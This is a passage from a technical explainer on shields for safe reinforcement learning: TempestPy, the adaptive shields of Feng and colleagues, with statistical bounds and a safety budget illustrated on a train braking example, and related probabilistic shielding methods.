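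*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library with ready-made shield wrappers for Gymnasium. Its `PostShieldWrapper` replaces unsafe actions, as in the code above, and its `PreShieldWrapper` is for preemptive shielding. The user supplies a safety property, a model written in the PRISM language, and a function τ that translates the agent's observations into model states.

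TempestPy's monitor uses the *risk* of each action, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state before training, and the shield rejects actions whose risk exceeds a threshold δ. In the cell example, the risk of "right" is 0 in cell 0, 0.1 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 2. With δ = 0.05, the shield makes the same decisions as the monitor in the table. With δ = 0.1, it permits "right" in cell 1, so the agent can go over the cliff.

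The threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk can be much higher. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of immediate failure, has about a 64 per cent chance of failing. The calculation may also cover only a limited period, as in one of the paper's code examples, which uses a threshold of 0.05 and counts only failures within 15 steps.

In some states, every action's risk may exceed the threshold. If cell 2 were so slippery that even "stay" led over the cliff one time in ten, a shield with δ = 0.05 would have no acceptable action there. `PreShieldWrapper` then permits only the actions with the lowest risk. This keeps the program running, but the agent may exceed the designer's threshold.

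With `PostShieldWrapper`, the user decides how to replace a rejected action. If the replacement is the permitted action that the agent currently values most, it changes as the agent's values change during training, so the wrapped process is no longer a fixed MDP.

The paper tests the library in a grid world where slippery tiles may send the agent into lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid world, a shielded agent with a threshold of zero learned to reach its goal and avoid a patrolling opponent, while the unshielded agent did not learn to avoid it.

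Both grid worlds come from MiniGridSafe, a companion library that generates the PRISM model directly from the environment, so the model matches the environment without a hand-written τ. MiniGridSafe can also model actions that sometimes repeat, so the shield can account for the repetitions.

For other environments, the user has to write τ, and a mistake can invalidate the guarantee. TempestPy stores every model state individually, which limits it to small models, so τ has to round continuous quantities such as the train's position. In the previous section's example, a train moving at 30 metres per second may accelerate only if its position is at most 823.5 metres. If τ rounds positions down to the nearest metre, it maps 823.9 metres to 823, and the monitor lets the train accelerate. The train then cannot stop before 1,000.4 metres. Rounding both position and speed up would avoid this error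 if the model's transitions also allow for the rounding.

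## Tightening the shield from noisy measurements

On hilly track, the monitor cannot calculate the stopping distance exactly because the braking rate depends on an unmapped slope. Feng and colleagues model the slope as an unknown function and give the monitor a bound on it. Measurements tighten this bound while the train runs, and the designer does not have to redo the proof.

The physics of the model becomes

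Plant = t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a + f(x), y′ = kv, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

As before, f(x) is the acceleration that gravity adds at position x, and F is its known upper limit. The variable y is a running upper bound on f(x), explained below. The model also assumes that F is smaller than B, so the brakes can always slow the train, and that f(x) is never below −A. Finally, it assumes that f is *k-Lipschitz*, meaning that its values at two points d metres apart differ by at most kd.

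The shield evaluates the controller's tests while the train is running, so these tests cannot use f. They can use *bound parameters*, which are the upper or lower bounds the shield maintains on the unknowns. The physics and the safety condition can use unknowns but not bound parameters, because the track and the stopping point stay the same when the shield updates its bounds.

### Global and local bounds

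A *global* bound limits a quantity that is the same in every state. In another train model by Feng and colleagues, a throttle command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are fixed but unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_lo on θ and an upper bound φ_hi on φ, and uses θ_lo·B − φ_hi as the minimum rate at which full braking slows the train.

Suppose B is 4 metres per second squared, θ_lo is 0.8 and φ_hi is 0.5. The guaranteed braking rate is then 2.7, and a train at 30 metres per second needs 167 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, the rate rises to 3.7 and the distance falls to 122 metres. Since θ and φ never change, the shield can keep these bounds for the rest of the journey.

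The unknown can also be part of the safety condition. In one experiment, a robot must cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know. The bridge extends one metre to either side of its centre, and the shield keeps a lower and an upper bound on where the centre is. The shield lets the robot cross only at a point that is on the bridge wherever the centre lies between those bounds. Such a point exists only once the bounds are within two metres of each other.

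A *local* bound limits a quantity that depends on the current state. For the train on hilly track, the local bound is f̄, which satisfies f(x) ≤ f̄ at the train's current position x. The shield computes f̄ just before each decision. A second later, a train travelling at 30 metres per second is 30 metres further on, where the descent may be steeper and f̄ may be too low.

The invariant has to hold throughout the motion, so it cannot contain f̄ and uses y instead. Before each decision, the controller sets y to the smaller of y and f̄. While the train moves, y grows at rate kv. The train covers v metres per second and f rises by at most k per metre, so f(x) cannot exceed y.

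### Carrying the bound along the braking path

The shield extends the bound to the track ahead in the same way as in the first section's example of a flat line. In the general form that Feng and colleagues use, f cannot exceed the following value before the train stops:

G = min(F, y + k·v²/(2(B − F)))

With B − G as the guaranteed braking rate, the main condition of the invariant is

x + v²/(2(B − G)) ≤ e

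The invariant also requires v ≥ 0 and y ≥ f(x).

In one experiment, B is 4, F is 2.5 and k is 0.002. Using F alone, the shield must allow 300 metres for a train at 30 metres per second to stop. If the shield has just established that y = 0, f can rise to at most 0.6 over the next 300 metres, so the brakes deliver at least 3.4 and the train stops within about 132 metres.

The shield could repeat the calculation, starting from 132 metres instead of 300. Over that distance f can rise only to about 0.26, which reduces the stopping distance to about 121 metres. Feng and colleagues do the calculation only once. A designer who wanted the extra metres would have to prove that the more complicated invariant still holds after every period.

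The proof that braking preserves the invariant relies on the fact that G never increases while the train brakes. The first term of G, y, grows at the rate kv, but the second shrinks at least as fast because the train slows at a rate of at least B − F. A braking rate guaranteed when the train starts to brake therefore remains guaranteed until the train stops.

The test for acceleration applies the same formula to the worst state the train could be in one period later, assuming gravity adds the full F throughout that period. From 30 metres per second, with A = 4 and T = 1, the train travels at most 33.25 metres and reaches at most 36.5 metres per second. With y = 0, the monitor permits acceleration if at least 252 metres remain, while a fixed shield based only on F requires 477 metres.

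This test is more conservative than necessary. If y = 0, gravity can add at most about 0.07 during the next second, but the test allows for 2.5. Using the smaller figure would reduce the 252 metres to about 216, but would again require a new proof.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also combines a statistical bound with a Lipschitz constant, but applies them to a prediction of the next state. The true next state lies within a distance Γ of the predicted one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, the shield permits only actions whose predicted margin exceeds 2LΓ. The method needs no formula for the physics, but it guarantees safety only at the next step, while the train's invariant covers the whole journey.

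### Why a tighter bound must not make a state unsafe

An invariant may contain global bound parameters, as in the throttle model:

x + v²/(2(θ_lo·B − φ_hi)) ≤ e

When the shield updates θ_lo, the left-hand side changes even though the train has not moved. If the update made the condition false, the train would be in a state the proof does not cover, and the shield might have no safe action to execute.

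Feng and colleagues therefore add a fourth obligation to the three for a fixed shield. The invariant must be *monotone*, meaning that a state that satisfies it still satisfies it after any bound is tightened. The condition above is monotone because raising θ_lo or lowering φ_hi only increases the guaranteed braking rate.

Suppose a designer mistakenly used an upper bound θ_hi in place of θ_lo. With θ_hi = 1.2, B = 4 and φ_hi = 0, the formula gives a stopping distance of 94 metres at 30 metres per second, so a train with 95 metres left satisfies it. If a measurement then lowers θ_hi to 1.1, the distance becomes 102 metres and the train no longer satisfies the formula. The monotonicity check catches this error, though the formula would fail other obligations too because it overestimates how well the train brakes.

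On hilly track, new information affects the invariant through y. Lowering y can only lower G and shorten the stopping distance, so the update preserves the invariant.

### Three ways to compute a bound

The designer lists the permitted ways of computing bounds in an *inference strategy*. For the train on hilly track, it has three assignments:

```
f̄ := F
f̄ := BEST i : f̄ᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|
f̄ := AGGREGATE i : ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| AND ηᵢ
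```

In control period i of the train's history, the train was at position xᵢ with the bound f̄ᵢ, and its sensor gave the reading ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an unknown random error. The inference module carries out the assignments and keeps a new value only if it is tighter than the current one. Each assignment creates a proof obligation for the designer.

The first is a *direct* assignment. It requires that the assumptions imply f(x) ≤ F, which they do immediately. It also gives f̄ a value even if the sensor has delivered nothing.

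BEST reuses earlier bounds. The designer must prove that if f is k-Lipschitz and f(xᵢ) ≤ f̄ᵢ, then f(x) ≤ f̄ᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|. As long as the train moves forward, y already includes this adjustment to its latest bound. BEST becomes useful when the train returns to a stretch of track it measured on an earlier run, because |x − xᵢ| is then small again. The agent's inference policy lists the earlier periods to try, since some strategies combine several periods and checking every combination could take too long.

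AGGREGATE computes a bound from readings. The shield can calculate the part before AND, and the part after it contains the error. The designer must prove that f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ, given the Lipschitz condition and the definition of ωᵢ. The inequality involves no probabilities, so the designer can prove it in KeYmaera X like the other obligations. The inference policy chooses a failure probability ε and a weight for each reading.

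Some bounds are valid only under a condition, which the designer attaches with the keyword WHEN. In the throttle model, a reading is ω = θu + φ − η. Subtracting two readings eliminates φ:

θ = (ωⱼ − ωᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ) + (ηⱼ − ηᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ)

The strategy uses this formula when uⱼ > uᵢ. Pairs of readings are more informative when their commands differ more. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and ε is 10⁻⁷. Two commands that differ by 8, such as full acceleration and full braking, determine θ to within about 0.09, but two that differ by 0.5 leave a margin of about 1.5, which is useless if θ is close to 1.

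The bound φ_hi comes from ω − θ_hi·u, where θ_hi is an upper bound on θ, but only when the command u ≤ 0. Using θ_hi in place of θ then overstates φ, which is the safe direction, whereas it would understate φ for positive commands.

Feng and colleagues call an assignment *sound* if the bound it sets is wrong with probability at most ε, for every history and every value of the unknowns that the model allows. They prove that if the obligations hold, every assignment the strategy can produce is sound, whichever weights and probabilities the inference policy picks. The policy must make these choices without seeing the readings, for reasons a later section explains.

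Direct and BEST assignments have an ε of zero, so they add no risk of their own, although any error in the bound that BEST starts from carries over. For AGGREGATE, the proof has to derive a number from an inequality that contains an unknown error.

### The margin for Gaussian noise

Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The obligation for AGGREGATE gives one inequality per reading:

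f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ

Choose weights λᵢ that are not negative and sum to 1. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives

f(x) ≤ Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + Σλᵢηᵢ

The shield can calculate the first sum but not the second. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, and here it has mean 0 and standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²). Let z be the number that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. Then the second sum exceeds σ·z·√(Σλᵢ²) with probability ε, so with probability at least 1 − ε,

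f(x) ≤ Σλᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σ·z·√(Σλᵢ²)

The last term is the safety margin for noise. With n equally weighted readings, Σλᵢ² is 1/n and the margin is σz/√n.

Feng and colleagues test the train with a poor sensor (σ = 1 m/s²). For ε = 10⁻⁷, z is about 5.2, so a single reading has a margin of about 5.2 m/s². The shield already has an upper bound of 2.5 on f, so it would almost always discard the result. A hundred readings reduce the margin to 0.52.

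If the hundred readings average zero, the bound on f is 0.52, the brakes deliver at least 3.48, and the assumed braking distance from 30 metres per second falls from 300 metres to about 129. This leaves out the terms that contain k, which add less than a metre in this experiment because k is only 0.00001 and the line is a kilometre long. A batch of 20 readings, the size one of the tested policies uses, has a margin of 1.16 and gives a distance of about 159 metres.

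The margin depends only weakly on ε. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ raises z from 5.2 to 6.0, so a bound that is a hundred times less likely to fail needs a margin only 15 per cent wider. Dividing a small safety budget among many calculations, as the next section describes, therefore widens each margin only slightly.

Averaging helps only against independent errors. If the sensor always read 0.6 too low, the average of a hundred readings would also be 0.6 too low, and a margin of 0.52 would not cover it.

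### Many readings or recent ones

Spreading the weights over many readings reduces the margin for noise, but it also brings in readings from further back, which increases the average of k|x − xᵢ|.

Suppose the train takes a reading every d metres and gives the latest n readings equal weight, the last of them at its current position. Their average distance from the train is d(n − 1)/2, so the total allowance on top of the average reading is

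kd(n − 1)/2 + σz/√n

This is smallest when n is about (σz/(kd))^(2/3). At 30 metres per second, with one reading per second, d is 30. For the poor sensor on smooth track, the formula gives about 670 readings. The experiment's runs last at most 100 steps, so every reading in a run helps tighten the shield.

In the other setting, the sensor is precise and the track irregular, with σ = 0.001 and k = 0.002. The formula now gives fewer than one reading, so the best choice is the latest reading alone, with a margin of about 0.005. A second reading from 30 metres back would lower the noise margin by 0.0015 but add 0.03 for distance.

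Timing matters just as much on this track. At 30 metres per second, y grows by 0.06 every second. The table compares two policies for a train that holds this speed on level stretches, where the readings are close to zero.

| Policy | Bound on f at the train | Assumed braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading, every second | 0.005 | 133 m |
| Average of 20 readings, just calculated | 0.57 | 159 m |
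| The same average, 19 seconds later | 1.71 | 266 m |

The shield loses most of the improvement that each batch of 20 measurements gives it over the fixed 300-metre limit before the next batch is ready. In the experiments, calculating a new bound at every step worked better than using batches of 20 on the irregular track, but worse with the poor sensor.

Equal weights are close to optimal, but the bound is smallest when the weights decrease linearly with distance and reach zero at a cut-off, beyond which readings are not worth including. An agent can learn the weights, so a designer does not have to specify them. This is safe because any weights give a sound bound, and poor ones only make the shield more restrictive.

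### When the noise is not Gaussian

For other kinds of noise, the shield may have no exact formula for the tail of the weighted error, but it can then use a *concentration inequality*, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. In a third train experiment, the error is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 metres per second squared, and F is 3. The shield calculates a new bound whenever it has 20 readings from within 100 metres. At the start of training, if 20 steps have passed since the last calculation, it allots a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the new bound.

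Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance: a random quantity strays more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/c². For this bound to equal ε, c must be 1/√ε, which is 2,000 here. The uniform error has a standard deviation of 0.173, and the average of 20 such errors has one of 0.0387. The margin is therefore about 77 metres per second squared, nearly eight times the acceleration of free fall. With such a large margin, an agent whose shield used this inequality did no better than one whose shield did not learn.

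Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of each error instead. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, states it for independent variables Xᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ. Their sum exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

For a sum S with mean 0 and any s > 0, the proof bounds the probability that S ≥ t by e^(−st) times the expected value of e^(sS). Because the variables are independent, this expected value is a product with one factor for each variable. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most exp(s²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8). Choosing s = 4t/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)² gives the result.

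In a weighted average, the variable λᵢηᵢ has a range of λᵢ(b − a), where a and b are the limits of a single error. The probability is then at most exp(−2t²/((b − a)²Σλᵢ²)). Setting this equal to ε and solving for t gives the margin:

t = (b − a)·√(Σλᵢ²·ln(1/ε)/2)

For 20 equal weights, b − a = 0.6 and ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, the margin is 0.37.

The appendix of Feng and colleagues states the correct inequality, but the margin it derives mistakenly has a factor of ln(1/√ε) instead of its square root. The printed margin is safe but wider than necessary for small ε (about 1.02 in this case), and too narrow for ε above roughly 0.14. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) derives the same inequality for weighted averages, which leads to the margin with the square root.

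Even the correct margin of 0.37 is wider than necessary. Each error is at most 0.3, so their average is too, and a margin of 0.3 always holds. Hoeffding's inequality gives a narrower margin only with 31 or more readings.

The inequality is loose here because it allows for the worst distribution with the given range, in which every error is either −0.3 or 0.3. A uniform error is usually smaller, so repeating the proof with the uniform distribution (a *Chernoff bound*) limits each factor to exp(0.015s²) instead of exp(0.045s²) and divides the margin by √3. The table gives the margins in metres per second squared for equal weights and ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

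| Method | 1 reading | 20 readings | 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 346 | 77 | 35 |
| Hoeffding | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Largest possible error | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chernoff, uniform noise | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

All the statistical margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies the Chebyshev margin by ten but the Hoeffding margin by less than 1.2.

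Designers who know less about the noise can use other refinements. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables* (2024) notes that Bernstein's inequality, which uses both range and variance, can be tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance is low. For the 20 uniform errors, it reduces the margin modestly, from 0.37 to about 0.30. *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables* (2025) improves on Hoeffding's general inequality for variables with different ranges, which arise when the weights are unequal. The shield can use any of these bounds, or the smallest of several margins calculated for the same weights and ε, without changing the dL proofs. The only requirement is that the error exceeds the chosen margin with probability at most ε.

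AGGREGATE also works with yes-or-no evidence. In an experiment on avoiding collisions between aircraft, the shield can permit gentler manoeuvres if an approaching aircraft is known to follow the avoidance rules. A radio call and an analysis of the other aircraft's path can each indicate this, and each indication is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴. The shield's allowed error probability is only 10⁻⁷ per run, so one indication is not enough. Two independent indications are both wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit. If a single fault could make both indications wrong, multiplying the probabilities would understate the risk.

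## The adaptive shield step by step and its safety theorem

An adaptive shield may respond differently to the same request at the same position and speed. On the irregular track, when the train is moving at 30 metres per second with 300 metres left, the shield lets it accelerate if the shield has just established that y = 0, but not if the shield has only the global limit F. A state that contains only position and speed is therefore not enough for an MDP.

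Feng and colleagues solve this by adding to the state everything else that affects the shield's next decision. A state of their wrapped process has four parts, (s, h, b, ε_rem):

- s is the state of the original environment.
- h is the history. For each earlier control period, it holds the environment's state, the set of readings from that period that are still unused, and the local bounds the shield computed then.
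- b holds the current values of the global bounds.
- ε_rem is the remaining safety budget.

The history determines which readings a new bound can use, and the budget determines whether the shield may compute it. With both in the state, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, as an MDP requires.

An action also has two parts, a control action and an inference action. The inference action specifies which readings to combine, how to weight them and how much of the budget to use. For example, the agent might propose to accelerate and to average its 20 unused readings with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

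The history records which readings exist but not their values. In the formal definition, the shield draws a reading's value only when an inference uses it, even if the train passed that spot long ago. Feng and colleagues chose this definition because storing values that the agent may not see would make the process only partially observable, which would complicate the proofs. Real sensors measure immediately, so a real implementation keeps the values where the agent cannot read them. The agent cannot tell the two versions apart, because the errors are independent and the shield uses each reading in only one step.

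The shield for hilly track also needs y, the running bound on the slope. In the model, y is a state variable, like the train's position. But the environment receives only the executed action, so it cannot lower y when the shield finds a tighter bound. An implementation therefore has to store and update y in the wrapper.

### One step of the wrapper

The earlier wrapper for a fixed shield now becomes the following, again in simplified form:

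```
function step(control, inference):
    bounds = copy(global_bounds)
    requests = strategy(inference)
    values = take_readings(history, requests)
    mark_used(history, requests)
    for parameter, formula, eps in requests:
        if eps > budget:
            continue
        budget = budget - eps
        new = evaluate(formula, s, history, values, bounds)
        if new is defined and is_tighter(new, bounds, parameter):
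            bounds[parameter] = new
    history.append(s, available_readings(s), local(bounds))
    global_bounds = global(bounds)

    m = model_state(s)
    if monitor(m, model_action(control), bounds):
        executed = control
    else:
        executed = env_action(fallback(m, bounds))
    s, reward, done = env.step(executed)
    return (s, history, global_bounds, budget), reward, done, executed
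```

The wrapper first turns the inference action into a list of requests. Each request names a bound parameter, a formula for its new value and a cost ε. The wrapper then takes the readings the formulas need and marks them as used. Several requests in the same step can share a reading, but later steps cannot use it, for reasons the next section explains. In the published algorithm, using one reading from a control period uses up all the others from that period. For example, if an aircraft measures an intruder's altitude and speed in the same second but its requests use only the speed, the altitude reading is lost.

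Next, the wrapper goes through the requests in order. It skips any request that needs more than the remaining budget. Otherwise it deducts the amount needed, computes the new value and keeps it only if it is tighter than the current bound.

Suppose the train has the poor sensor from the previous section (σ = 1 m/s²) and a budget of 10⁻⁷. The track is long and level, and the readings average zero. The agent makes three requests at different times:

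| Request | Computed bound on f | Bound the shield keeps | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readings, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.23 | 1.23 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 reading, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.49 | 2.5, the global limit F | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40 readings, ε = 7 × 10⁻⁸ | none | 2.5, the global limit F | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first request reduces the distance that the train, travelling at 30 metres per second, needs for permission to accelerate, from 477 metres to about 274. The second has the same cost but no effect. The running bound y stays at about 1.23 because the controller only replaces it with a lower, tighter value.

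The third request would have produced a bound of about 0.83, but it needs more than the remaining budget. The agent still loses the 40 readings, because the algorithm marks readings as used before it checks the budget. An implementation could safely check the budget first. Whether the shield skips a request depends only on how much budget the request needs and how much remains, so a skipped request reveals nothing about the readings.

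To stay safe, the shield has to count the failure probability ε of every bound it computes, even when the new bound is no improvement. Suppose the current bound already equals the true value, so that any tighter bound is wrong. If the shield counted ε only for improvements, it would then count only the wrong bounds. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and fresh readings each time, a million attempts could have nearly a 10 per cent chance of producing a wrong bound, even though a limit of 10⁻⁷ on the total counted would allow them all.

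The wrapper carries out direct and BEST assignments even when the budget is zero, because they use none of it. The monitor therefore always has a value for f̄ on hilly track.

The wrapper adds the current state and its readings to the history only after the inference, so a reading becomes usable one control period after the train takes it. At 30 metres per second on the irregular track, the train travels 30 metres in that time, which adds 0.06 to the bound and raises the assumed braking distance from about 133 to 135 metres.

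The rest of the step works as it does for a fixed shield, except that the monitor and the fallback use the new bounds. The order matters here too, because if the wrapper ran the monitor before the inference, the monitor might use a local bound from the previous position that no longer holds.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem of Feng and colleagues has three conditions:

- The designer has proved all the obligations for the shield, including those for the inference strategy.
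- The environment is compatible with the shield's model. For an adaptive shield, this includes the sensors, whose errors must follow the distribution that the model states.
- The starting state satisfies the invariant, and the initial bounds are correct.

If the wrapped process then starts with an empty history and a safety budget of ε, the probability that every state of the run is safe is at least 1 − ε.

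This probability applies to the whole run, however long it lasts. With a budget of zero, the shield can use only direct and BEST assignments, and the run is safe with certainty. With a budget of 1, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof extends the induction for a fixed shield. A state of the wrapped process is *consistent* if the invariant holds, all current and past bounds are correct, the history lists only readings that were available, and the remaining budget is not negative. A consistent state is safe because the invariant implies safety. The main lemma is that, whatever action the agent takes in a consistent state, the next state is also consistent with probability at least 1 − c, where c is the amount of budget the shield uses during that step.

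To prove the lemma, follow the wrapper through one step:

1. Marking readings as used only removes them from the history, so the state stays consistent.
2. Each new bound is wrong with probability at most its cost ε, because the inference strategy is sound and the sensors behave as the model says. If the bound is correct, the invariant still holds, because it is monotone. The probability that any of the new bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their costs, which is c.
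3. If all the bounds are correct, the rest of the step follows the argument for a fixed shield: a permitted action exists, and executing it in a compatible environment preserves the invariant.

Only the second step can fail, so the next state is consistent with probability at least 1 − c.

The theorem follows by adding up the steps. Let cₜ be the amount of its budget that the shield uses in step t. This amount may depend on everything the agent has done so far, but the requests and the remaining budget determine it before the shield accesses any readings. Given the run up to that point, the probability that step t produces the first inconsistent state is at most cₜ. The probability that an inconsistent state ever occurs is therefore at most the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …. The shield never exceeds its total budget ε, so this sum is at most ε in every run, and so is its expected value.

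The argument does not require errors in different bounds to be independent. Two bounds that share a reading may well be wrong together, but the probability that at least one is wrong is still at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for each.

If the bound f̄ is slightly too low, the train may still stop in time, because the test for acceleration is conservative in other ways. However, the shield cannot correct a global bound that is too tight. Suppose the true braking factor θ is 1 and an unlucky set of readings gives a lower bound θ_lo of 1.05. Later readings may give a correct bound of 0.95, but the shield will reject it because it is less tight. The shield then overestimates the train's braking for the rest of the run.

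### When the budget runs out

An agent that has used up its budget is still safe as long as the shield's existing statistical bounds are correct. The budget limits the probability that a bound is wrong, and once it runs out, the shield computes no new bounds. The monitor and fallback keep using the existing ones, so the proof for a fixed shield covers every later step.

How permissive the shield remains depends on the type of bound. Global bounds stay as tight as they were, but on hilly track y grows as the train moves. On the irregular track, y rises from 0 to the global limit of 2.5 after 1,250 metres, and the shield is then as restrictive as one that has taken no measurements. On the smooth track, y grows by 0.01 per kilometre, so an old bound remains useful for much longer. The shield can still reuse earlier bounds through BEST.

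### One environment or many

Feng and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent in the wrapped process, which require different budget accounting. In the first, the agent stays in one fixed environment, and a single budget covers all its training. In one experiment, a train learns to climb the same hill over 80,000 steps with a total budget of 10⁻³. When an episode ends, the train returns to the start, but the wrapper must keep the history, the global bounds and the remaining budget. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so there are at least 800. If the `reset` function refilled the budget after each episode, the total could reach 0.8.

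Each time the train in this experiment computes a bound, it uses a fraction of the *remaining* budget equal to the number of steps since the last bound divided by 80,000. If it computes a bound every 20 steps, each bound uses 1/4,000 of what is left. The budget therefore never runs out, and about 37 per cent remains after 4,000 bounds. The 4,000th bound uses about 9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the first, but its Hoeffding margin is only about 3 per cent wider.

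In the second approach, *meta-learning*, each episode may take place in a different environment, such as a track with a new slope profile. Old bounds would be invalid there, so the wrapper clears the history and restores the initial bounds at the start of every episode. It also provides a new budget, and the theorem applies to each episode separately. The probability of a failure anywhere in training is then at most the budget per episode times the number of episodes.

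In the experiments, the budget is 10⁻⁷ per episode. If each episode lasts the maximum of 100 steps, 400,000 training steps make 4,000 episodes, and the total is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴. If each episode lasted only 40 steps, there would be 10,000 episodes and the total would be 10⁻³.

The same calculation applies after training. A train that makes 20 runs a day for 30 years makes 219,000 runs, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ per run allows a total failure probability of about 2 per cent. A designer should therefore set the budget per run by dividing the acceptable risk over the system's whole life by the expected number of runs.

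If the budget times the number of episodes exceeds 1, that product no longer usefully limits the probability of failure, but it still limits the expected number of episodes with a failure. Feng and colleagues tested a budget of 0.1 per episode on the smooth track with the poor sensor, which allows an expected 400 failures over 4,000 episodes. The shielded train crashed 124 times on average during training, more than the unshielded train's 94. With a budget of 10⁻³, the shielded train crashed 0.3 times on average, and with 10⁻⁵ or less it did not crash.

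In meta-learning, the agent can also learn when to use its budget. The full history is too large and variable for an ordinary neural network, so Feng and colleagues give the network a summary. It contains the environment's state, the current bounds, the step number, the number of unused readings of each type and the remaining budget. They also add a small reward for each step that ends with budget left, to discourage waste. In the train example, the trained agent uses no budget in the last few steps before the station, where it has to brake anyway. The summary leaves out some of the history, which may make learning harder but does not affect safety.

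The agent may also have to act to obtain readings. In the bridge experiment, the robot can measure the bridge's position only with its lamp on and within 5 metres of it, and the measurements are more precise closer to the river. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 with the lamp off and 0.2 with it on. The trained robot approaches the river with the lamp off, then switches it on and follows the bank until it detects the bridge. It then uses some of its budget on a bound and crosses. With the inference module off, the shield never lets the robot cross, and the robot's average return is −5.0, the total penalty for waiting 50 steps with the lamp off.

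### Budgets for risks in the environment

Other shields use a budget for the randomness of the environment itself. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows with an example why such shields are difficult to design. The environment sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, the agent can choose a safe action or one that leads to certain failure, and the designer tolerates a failure probability of 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the state that the agent reaches, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. The paper proves that, in general, no shield can enforce the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

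*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this problem by making the agent divide the risk in advance. The method adds to each state a *safety level* q, the highest probability of failure still allowed from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed q. Each level must also be at least the shield's estimate of the minimum risk from that state, and this estimate must never be below the true minimum. In the example, the agent starts with q = 0.5 and can assign a level of 1 to one state and 0 to the other. It may then take the fatal action in the first state but not in the second.

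Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the augmented state stays within the overall limit. If the shield's estimates of the minimum risk are exact, the best such policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy in the original environment. However, their method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, which an adaptive shield lacks. Their budget, the safety level, can rise in one branch if it falls in another, while the budget of Feng and colleagues can only fall, because each statistical bound adds a new chance of error.

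*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to unknown probabilities. It uses samples to estimate an interval for each probability, then assumes the worst case within those intervals. This requires two tolerances, one for the chance that some interval misses the true value and one for failures when all the intervals are correct. The first is 5 per cent in the experiments. The samples come from a simulator before the shield is used, whereas the train collects its readings as it runs.

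*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a risk limit for each step in advance, and the limits must sum to at most the total tolerance. For a run of 100 steps and a total tolerance of 10⁻³, each step could have a limit of 10⁻⁵. The shield accepts a proposed action if the risk of taking it and then switching to a backup policy is below that step's limit. Fixed limits are easier to implement than a learned policy for allocating risk, but the agent cannot carry unused risk allowance from an easy stretch to a harder one.

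## Which agents the guarantee covers, and on what conditions

The safety theorem makes no assumption about the agent, because an agent can affect the wrapped process only by choosing actions and the proof covers every action. By the lemma in the previous section, an action a that uses an amount c(a) of the budget in a consistent state leads to an inconsistent one with probability at most c(a). If the agent chooses each action a with probability π(a), the probability that the step goes wrong is at most

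Σ π(a) c(a)

which is the expected amount of budget used.

The guarantee holds however the agent computes the probabilities π(a). The agent can remember the whole run or change its policy after every step, and a neural network halfway through training is as safe behind the shield as a fully trained one. Feng and colleagues conclude that a shield can protect any agent "regardless of how it is implemented" and call environment wrappers "agent-agnostic by construction".

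### Three agents on the same track

The train is again on level track, with A = B = 4 metres per second squared, decisions every second and the stopping point at 1,000 metres. It starts at rest at position 0. As before, D = x + v²/8 is the point where the train would stop under full braking. A second of braking leaves D unchanged, while a second of acceleration raises it by 2v + 4. The monitor permits acceleration only if D would stay at or below 1,000.

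The first agent is a script that requests acceleration every second and ignores everything it observes.

| Time | Position | Speed | D | Response to "accelerate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | permitted |
| 15 s | 450 m | 60 m/s | 900 m | rejected |
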